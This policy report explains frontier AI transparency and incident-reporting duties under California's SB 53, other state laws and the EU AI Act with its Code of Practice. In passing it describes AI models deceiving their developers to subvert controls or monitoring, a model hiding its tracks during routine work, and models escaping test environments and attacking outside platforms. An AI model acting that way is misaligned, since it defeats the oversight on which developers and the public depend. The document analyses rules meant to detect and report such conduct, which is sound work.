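# Mandated transparency and incident reporting for frontier AI developers

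## What frontier AI developers are asked to disclose and why

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, answer chemistry questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and some of these abilities could also help someone build a weapon or break into a network. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that require the companies that develop these models to disclose how they manage the most serious of these dangers, and the European Union's AI Act contains related duties. California's law, the earliest of the state laws, requires each large company to set, publish and follow its own safety standard, but does not specify how safe a model has to be.

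### How the laws pick out a frontier model

SB 53, the California statute, defines frontier models by training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as additions and multiplications, used to adjust a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) during training. Under the statute's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need over 3,000 years to perform that many, while 100,000 such chips running without any loss would need about twelve days. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk".

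Compute is a stand-in for capability. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a practical measure because a developer can estimate it when budgeting a training run, whereas test results exist only once the model does, and effects on society appear only after release. A company therefore knows early whether the rules apply to it. But developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less compute, so a fixed threshold may come to miss models that matter. Under SB 53, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and recommends whether to change them, with the first review due by January 2027. The statute also limits its heavier duties to "large" developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, together with their affiliates.

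### Why the developer knows more than anyone else

A developer chooses the training data, tests the model for dangerous abilities, uses it internally before release, and afterwards can hold records of how customers use it. Most outsiders see only a chat window or a programming interface. Some companies let anyone download the weights, which allows much deeper study, but outsiders still can't learn from the weights what the company tested for or what it decided to tolerate. Bommasani and colleagues found that terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers who look for flaws even in a public model may face a ban or legal action.

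The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on how much they had made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against those risks, and 15% for the effects of the models once in use. The index used reports that the developers themselves submitted, so it measures how much they were willing to publish, not whether what they published was true.

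The developer's advantage is limited, though. Bommasani and colleagues point out that companies do not fully understand their own models either, because the technology is young and changes quickly. Mandatory disclosure can reveal only what a company has already learned, so reports will omit any ability that nobody tested for.

### Four duties, and how each could reduce harm

The state laws concentrate on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. California's list covers a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or certain serious crimes without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Everyday harms such as biased answers mostly fall outside this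 list. The laws impose four kinds of duty related to catastrophic risk, and California's version shows how these duties differ.

A safety framework is a company's written policy for severe risks, published on its website. It sets out how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then adds, how it protects the weights from theft, and who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the policy. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks and forbids materially false statements about that compliance. The state's Attorney General can enforce these requirements, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The framework therefore reduces harm mainly by letting the state penalize companies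 that break their commitments. This works only if the commitments are specific enough to make a violation clear, and a company that writes its own rules has a reason to keep them vague. Somebody also has to notice the violation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

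Each transparency report covers a single model. A developer must publish one when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version, either separately or inside a system card, the longer technical document that companies often issue anyway. The report covers intended uses and restrictions, and large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It works mainly through public pressure, since customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can all read it. Bommasani and colleagues expect a "race to the top", in which a company that skips a precaution attracts scrutiny. Their argument relies on the large assumption that somebody has verified the disclosures. SB 53 also weakens the pressure by letting a company publish the report at the moment of release, so the public may learn of a worrying test result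 on the same day that it gets the model.

Developers send incident reports to an authority, which in California is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The legislature's stated purpose was to warn officials of dangers while they can still respond. One company's report could also help others, since different models often share weaknesses, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards may well defeat another's. But this depends on companies being willing to report. Bommasani and colleagues cite low compliance with rules for reporting adverse vaccine reactions, even where the rules are mandatory, and suggest that such systems work best for risks that companies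 and regulators both want to catch.

The remaining duty covers models that the public may not have seen. A company can use a new model internally for research or programming before releasing it, and during that time there may be no transparency report. Biosecurity rules similarly apply to dangerous research whether or not a laboratory releases its results. In California, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from state public-records law, and only officials with a specific need may see them. They therefore can't create public pressure, but they can provide early warning and help educate lawmakers. Both uses depend on whether Cal OES has staff who can judge the summaries, which are written by the company and may omit details an expert would want to see.

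All four duties could also lead to better laws later, even if no company changes its behaviour now. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presents SB 53 as a model for "evidence-generating" measures of this kind. From 2027, Cal OES must give the governor and the legislature an annual anonymised account of the incidents it has reviewed. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed stricter rules on 18 November 2026, before the first account was due. They included baseline standards set by the state, independent testing, wider incident reporting and a power to order a dangerous model shut down (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting as well (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech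 Policy Roundup*, 2026). Newsom's proposals followed dozens of incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and attacked outside platforms. That sequence is consistent with the theory that evidence leads to better law, but lawmakers may have learned of the incidents from victims or newspapers rather than through the new reporting duties.

### The voluntary promises that came first

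Companies had promised much of this before any law required it. In 2023, the Biden White House obtained commitments from leading developers that included public reports on their models. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which they again promised openness toward the public and agreed to give more detail to trusted parties, including their home governments. Many companies later published safety frameworks.

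When the California legislature passed SB 53, it found that publishing frameworks was an established best practice among the major developers, but it legislated because not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. People inside the industry had made a similar complaint. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees released an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It said that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only "weak obligations" to share what they know about risks, as quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier state bill. Voluntary promises also gave regulators no specific duty to enforce. A company that fell short of its promise risked mainly its reputation, and outsiders often could not tell that it had fallen short.

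Turning promises into law probably changed little at first for the most careful companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 codifies what the major companies already claimed to do, and reports that Anthropic endorsed the bill because it largely matched the company's existing practice. The law matters more for developers that publish less than their rivals, and for any that would like to drop a commitment quietly when competition gets harder. A company can still weaken its framework under SB 53, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

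### The reasoning of "trust but verify"

The intellectual basis for California's law is the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Newsom requested it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill on the same models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the report, which was published on 17 June 2025. It neither supports nor opposes any particular bill. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already used the report's guiding phrase, "trust but verify", to describe the approach of SB 1047, and had urged future efforts to preserve that approach.

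The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey by 96 experts, says governments face an evidence dilemma. If a government acts on thin evidence, its rules may turn out useless or unnecessary. If it waits for proof, the harm may come first, possibly too fast to contain. Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, and more debate will not settle the matter without more data. From this, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early policy should aim to produce the data. The companies hold most of it and have much of the expertise, so the state should require them to disclose what they know and should draw on their judgement about how to manage risk. The companies also earn money from the models they assess, so somebody independent has to be able to check their claims.

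One argument for checking what developers disclose draws on the history of tobacco and oil companies. In the 1950s, medical studies linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies' own research found the same link, yet the industry funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal regulation, in 1966, required only one mild line of warning on the packet. Litigation eventually revealed what the companies had known and ended in a 1998 settlement, with payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Oil companies acted similarly. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative.

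These cases support verification more than disclosure. Independent evidence about smoking was public from the 1950s, yet the industry still confused the issue for years. The authors accept this and call transparency necessary but insufficient. They also say that they do not attribute the motives of tobacco or oil executives to AI companies. Their claim that outside assessment could have led to earlier action on climate change is plausible but remains conjecture.

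They propose three measures besides disclosure by the companies. Legal protection for outside researchers would let many more people test the models, including people with no commercial tie to the developer. Whistleblower protection would cover employees who see something the company has not reported. An incident-reporting system would start with a narrow definition of an incident, so that officials could still find the serious reports among the trivial ones, and officials would widen it as they learned what they were missing.

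One objection is that disclosure gives away trade secrets and exposes weaknesses to attackers. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry's practices are still so immature that companies could publish much more with almost no harm to trade secrets or security. Companies can publish facts that competitors already know and give more sensitive ones to the government alone. This argument is persuasive for general information about risks but less so for the details of a particular flaw, which Bommasani and colleagues would themselves release only with care and after advance notice to those who can fix it. A deeper worry is "transparency washing", where companies publish at length and nothing changes. Bommasani and colleagues have a weaker answer to this. They want a concrete plan for using the information, and they want it disclosed to the public so that journalists and researchers can act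 on it, but they concede that the effects of transparency are diffuse and hard to measure.

SB 53 borrows the report's language closely. The report names three key instruments for increasing transparency: whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing. The corresponding finding in the statute leaves out third-party evaluations. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but the law doesn't require them to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim, while Americans for Responsible Innovation sees no systematic means of doing so. Officials receive summaries and can sue over false ones, but this is only weak verification if they have no independent way to find out that a summary is false. California has since begun to fill the gap with SB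 813, a 2026 law that sets up a framework for independent verification organizations.

The dates below come from Brookings, National Law Review and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a study of the three state laws from October 2026.

| Law | Dates |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force since 1 August 2024 |
| California, SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Passed the legislature 12 June 2025; enacted by October 2026 |
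| Illinois, frontier AI law | Enacted by October 2026 |

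## California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts nearly all its duties in one short chapter of California's Business and Professions Code. The text that AGORA reproduces also protects whistleblowers and requires a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, though work on CalCompute can start only if the legislature funds it.

### Which companies the Act covers

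A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, because the definition includes anyone who "intends to use" the necessary computing power. Later training also counts toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company that uses 9 x 10^25 operations on the original run and another 2 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for good outputs) has crossed it. A company that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power probably falls outside the Act, since the definition refers to the computing power the company itself uses.

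The $500 million threshold for large developers counts gross revenue from every line of business, including the revenue of affiliates. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. A small AI laboratory inside a big conglomerate is therefore a large developer. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028.

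The legislature wanted to spare smaller companies, but it accepted in its findings that their models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that California might then need another law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft of the bill let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking. Under the enacted version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must pass a new bill to make. The department must also aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify. Outsiders can check revenue fairly easily, at least for companies that publish accounts, but training compute is much harder to check.

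SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It overrides any California city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### What a safety framework must describe

Only large developers have to write a safety framework, which must describe how the company approaches ten matters:

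1. Building national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices into the framework.
2. Setting thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them.
3. Applying safeguards in response to the test results.
4. Reviewing the tests and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.
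5. Using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
6. Updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model differs enough to need a new transparency report.
7. Protecting unreleased weights from tampering or theft, by insiders as well as outsiders.
8. Identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them.
9. Governing itself so that its staff carry all this out.
10. Assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

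Several of these apply well before release. A company must conduct a safety review when it decides to use a new model "extensively" internally, for example across its research teams, although the Act does not define the term. The company must review its framework at least once a year. It has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could apparently put the change into effect and release a model under it before outsiders know about the change.

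A company that leaves one of the ten topics out of its framework violates the Act even if it follows the framework fully, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document". It is less clear how much detail each topic needs, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues list this among the choices California still faces in implementing the law. Cal OES can't easily make that choice by itself because the Act gives it no general power to write rules about frameworks. The Attorney General would have to litigate the question, or the legislature would have to settle it.

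### What a developer publishes with a new model

Frontier developers of any size must include in their transparency reports their website, a way for people to contact them, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns the model's dangers, and a developer with revenue under $500 million need not include anything else.

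A large developer must summarize its risk assessments for the model, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. The Act requires only summaries, so the underlying test data can stay private. Companies may also redact what they publish for reasons such as trade secrets and security.

The duty begins when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not count, so a company can send an early version to testers without publishing anything.

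A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a report, but the Act doesn't define "substantially modified". Large developers write their own test into their frameworks. Smaller developers have no framework, so outsiders have no published test for judging whether their updates needed a report.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

By default, large developers send Cal OES their internal-use summaries every three months. A developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the agency in writing, and the Act does not require the agency's approval.

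A company's duty to carry out an assessment comes indirectly, from its framework rather than from this provision. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal-use risk, and the company must follow it. A company whose framework calls for one assessment a year would have little to send in the other three quarters. The Act also sets no minimum content for the summaries.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

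All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models. An event qualifies if it fits at least one of four descriptions:

1. **Compromised weights.** Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. **Realized catastrophic risk.** A catastrophic risk materializes and harm results.
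3. **Loss of control.** The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception of the developer.** A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The model must do this outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

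SB 53 treats compromised weights and loss of control as reportable incidents only if they physically harm someone, though a single minor injury is enough. If a foreign intelligence service copied all the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the law would not require the company to report the theft, even though the thieves could remove the model's safeguards and use it for anything. A model that escaped its operators' control and did $200 million of damage to computer systems without injuring anyone would also fall outside both categories.

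A catastrophic risk can be realized without anyone being injured, because the definition includes property damage. On the natural reading, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Property includes intangible property, which could cover data, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count. The Act also excludes risks from information that people could find in similar form outside an AI model, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

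Deception of the developer is the only kind of incident that requires no harm, so it is the only one likely to give officials an early warning. The model must deceive its own developer, not just a customer or an outside company, and the deception doesn't count if it happens during a test the developer designed to provoke it. The deception must also show a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. The Act gives no measure of this, and the developer makes the first judgement when it decides whether to file a report. If a model hid its tracks during routine programming work, a cautious company could use the Act's wording to justify reporting it, while a less cautious one could use the same wording to justify fixing the problem without a report, on the grounds that the risk had barely changed.

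The Act's whistleblower provisions define critical safety incidents more broadly than its reporting rules do. Under the whistleblower definition, compromised weights count even if the only result is property damage or loss. That definition helps determine which employees the Act protects but does not affect what companies must report. California officials said the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did not meet the reporting threshold.

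### Deadlines and contents of a report

Developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days, and must report one that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring may report an incident months after it happened and still be on time. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that qualify as critical safety incidents, so an alarming near miss that fits none of the four descriptions of such incidents triggers neither deadline.

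The Cal OES reporting form must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. The Act doesn't require the report to give the cause, the number of people affected or the company's response. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but doesn't have to. A lawful report could therefore lack the detail an official would need to warn other companies about a shared weakness.

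Members of the public can report incidents through the same channel. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public. The Act also encourages, but does not require, developers to report similar incidents involving less powerful models.

### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement that the Act forbids, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own framework. The Act does not specify how to count violations, such as whether ignoring a framework for a month is one violation or thirty. A single maximum penalty equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share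 for larger companies.

The penalty covers only large developers. National Law Review gives the same interpretation and adds that private parties can't sue over noncompliance. Smaller frontier developers also have duties under the Act, but the chapter that creates those duties sets no penalty for smaller developers that violate them.

SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so the state can also sue developers under those laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. But Bonta is also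 seeking restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to stop the alleged practices, whereas SB 53's penalty provision allows only monetary penalties. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, the state might also be able to use it against a smaller developer that breaches SB 53, although this is an inference from the wording of the two laws and courts may not accept it.

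### An example: $300 million in revenue

A developer that trained a general-purpose model using 2 x 10^26 operations, twice the compute threshold, would be a frontier developer. If it had no affiliates and earned $300 million last year, it would not be a large one. The table compares how the law would treat this developer at its current revenue and at revenue above $500 million.

| Duty or consequence | At $300 million | Above $500 million |
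|---|---|---|
| Publish the seven basic items when releasing a model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, within 15 days or 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers from retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Summarize risk assessments and their results at release | No | Yes |
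| Send Cal OES summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about following its framework | No | Yes |
| Give whistleblowers an anonymous internal channel | No | Yes |
| Face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Suppose the company's own tests, shortly before release, show that the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. If the company's revenue is $300 million, SB 53 lets it withhold those results and release the model with the basic report, provided it makes no false or misleading statement about the risk. If its revenue were above $500 million, it would have to publish a summary of the assessment and the results and follow whatever its framework required for such a model, even though the model would be equally dangerous in both cases.

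An acquisition can also change a developer's status without any growth in its own revenue. If a group that earned $250 million last year bought this developer, their combined revenue would be $550 million, and the developer would become large, apparently at once. The Act sets no grace period for writing the first framework.

### A law that sets no safety standard

SB 53's central choice is to let each large developer set the safety policy it must then follow, so very different policies can comply. One developer might promise to hold back any model that gives a biology graduate substantial help in making a pathogen, and to have outsiders test for this. Another might set its danger threshold so high that no foreseeable model will reach it, and explain that it rarely uses outside testers. Both appear to comply if their policies cover the ten topics and they follow what they wrote.

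The cautious developer also faces more legal risk, because it has made more promises that the state can penalize it for breaking. Public pressure offsets this only if customers or journalists read the two documents closely enough to notice the difference.

The legislature made this choice knowingly. The Assembly committee noted that the earlier draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans, and in a later analysis described the bill as taking a "very light-touch approach". The legislature found that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but the Act imposes no general duty to take such care.

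Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, makes the fullest case against this design. It rates SB 53 on ten principles from the AI Life Cycle Core Principles framework, using a four-level scale, and gives none the top level. It rates security, transparency and cooperation "partial"; safety, accountability, governance, reliability and human-centred design "vague"; and data stewardship and explainability "absent". The analysis concludes that adequate regulation needs demonstrated capabilities, verified compliance and institutions to oversee both, and that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It adds that the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher on several principles because it included deployment bans, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board.

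Some of these low scores matter little. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, and a law could reduce that risk considerably without requiring companies to document where their training data came from. California already has a separate law on that subject, according to the Legislative Counsel's digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The phrase "disclosure of intentions" is also a little unfair, because large developers must follow their frameworks and summarize the results of their risk assessments. But the analysis is right about the gaps that matter most for catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not give any official the power to stop a release, require independent auditors to check companies' claims, or require companies to show that they can shut their models down.

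Defenders of the design reply that nobody yet knows what a good standard would be. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A specific test for dangerous biological knowledge written into a 2025 statute might have been useless a year later, whereas a company can revise its framework in weeks. This is a strong argument against fixing particular tests and thresholds in law, but a weaker one against audits or shutdown procedures. A rule requiring independent checks of a company's results would not go out of date when the tests change.

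Singer, Bateman and colleagues rely more on the evidence the law should produce for later legislation. They say that more legislation should follow SB 53, and that California will need better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. By the time their work came out, two of the group had moved to organizations with a stake in how the law turns out, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Michael Chen to Cal OES. Their argument also depends on the law producing the right evidence. The definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses, and smaller developers disclose nothing about risk unless they have an incident to report, so lawmakers who wait for this evidence may learn least about the cases they most want to study.

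### Pressure to amend the Act

SB 53's main provisions appear to have remained unchanged through November 2026. The codified incident-reporting section in CounselStack, a legal database, has the same wording as the bill Newsom signed. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, from November 2026, still gives the same reporting deadline and thresholds for catastrophic risk.

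Pressure for change grew after the Hugging Face breach, including from OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

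The Governor of California announced the resulting recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They would reverse the Act's central choice by having the state set baseline standards. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, CalMatters reported, and make developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut their models down in an emergency. Legislators could introduce bills to make these changes from 7 December 2026, when they were due back in Sacramento. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

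## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety policies they write themselves. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring them to keep the risk itself under control, but the public may see less of how they do so. Article 53 requires documentation from the provider of every general-purpose model ("provider" is the Act's term for a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market). Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these short articles into procedures and deadlines.

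### Documents that every provider owes

Article 53 applies even to models that pose no serious danger. Providers must document certain information for authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

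The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers a standard form for the documentation. The form covers items such as the model's architecture, size, licence and release date, and marks who may see each one. Only the AI Office may see the exact number of parameters (weights). National authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range, such as 100 billion to 500 billion. The AI Office receives its items only on request, and it may request only what it strictly needs. The chapter encourages providers to consider publishing the documentation but does not require it, so the public mainly gets the training summary.

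### Safety duties for the most capable models

The Commission can change the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 training operations, without new legislation, unlike the officials who review California's threshold. The Act defines systemic risks as those that come from the most advanced capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely, including harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition doesn't require a particular number of deaths or amount of monetary damage. Large-scale manipulation of the public can therefore count, although it would mostly fall outside California's list.

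Article 55, which Prighter's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces, gives providers of these models four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use.
3. Track and document serious incidents, and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.
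4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattacks.

A company whose policy is too weak to control the risk can therefore violate Article 55 even if it follows that policy. But Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how many days "undue delay" means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter supplies many of these details.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

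### The safety framework

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. The first commitment is to adopt a safety framework, which must contain:

- the points during a model's life at which the company will run quick additional tests;
- the company's criteria for acceptable risk, normally as "tiers" of measurable capability, with at least one tier that the model has not reached;
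- the safeguards that each tier requires;
- an estimate of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far;
- whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the decision to go ahead with a model;
- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk;
- how the company will update the framework.

The forecast could give officials time to prepare for a more dangerous model, but California has no equivalent. The Code divides responsibility for risk among four roles. A board committee would typically oversee risk management, executives who run research or products would be responsible for the risks their work creates, an executive without such duties would monitor them, and an auditor would check whether the arrangements work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this division of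 responsibility was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification and supplied a detailed checklist.

A signatory may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own criteria. A lenient company could set these criteria too low, but every signatory must justify its criteria, add a safety margin for errors in its tests, and keep the framework at the state of the art. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. Under these clauses, a company judges a model by the danger it adds to what other models already pose.

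The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. It must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework and any updates within five business days of approving them. At least once a year after a model's release, the company must review whether the framework is adequate and record every departure from it, with reasons. The rule on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but not this review, so officials may have to ask for the record of departures.

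### The Model Report

Like California's transparency report, a Model Report describes a particular model at release, but it goes to the AI Office and is far more detailed. The provider must explain how it built the model and how people use it, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. The provider must also justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail.

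The report must also contain all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, a description of how the provider ran each test, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples can help officials spot misleading scores. For example, if a test of biological knowledge cut the model's answers off after a few lines, the model might appear harmless, but an official who read the answers could notice they were incomplete. Five samples will often be too few to reveal a subtle fault, but the AI Office can ask for more.

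Other parts describe the safeguards and their limits, how the weights are protected, and how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months. The provider must attach any available reports from independent evaluators. If it used no independent evaluators for its model evaluations, it must explain why it met the Code's conditions for going without them.

The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time it releases the model in the EU. The AI Office can accept a delay of up to 15 business days if it believes the provider is acting in good faith and receives an interim report that includes the justification for release. The provider must update the report if something seriously undermines that justification and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models. The AI Office doesn't have to approve a report before release, so officials may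 first read about a model's dangers on the day it is released.

A company does not need a Model Report for a model it uses only internally, because the report's deadline depends on the model's release. The company's framework must take such models into account, but unlike California, the Code does not require regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

### What reaches the public

The Code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must still describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. Signatories do not need to publish a summary for a model that meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a suitable reference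 model.

Under the Code, the provider first judges whether publication is necessary. California gives large developers no such choice, so a developer that sells the same model in both places will have to publish some information in California that the Code might let it withhold. The provider's discretion under the Code matters more for models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and for developers with revenue below $500 million, because in either case California does not require the developer to publish anything about how it assesses catastrophic risk.

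### Reporting a serious incident

Article 3 of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets a reporting deadline for each of these results and for serious cybersecurity breaches, which are not in the Act's definition.

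To find out about incidents, a signatory must check sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and tell customers and other outsiders how to report problems. The reporting deadline starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A direct or indirect role is enough, and the company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm.

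| Result of the model's involvement | Initial report due under the Code | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Not for the disruption alone |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days | Not for the breach alone |
| Death of a person | 10 days | If compromised weights, loss of control or a realized catastrophic risk caused it |
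| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | Injuries on the same conditions as deaths; property damage only above $1 billion |

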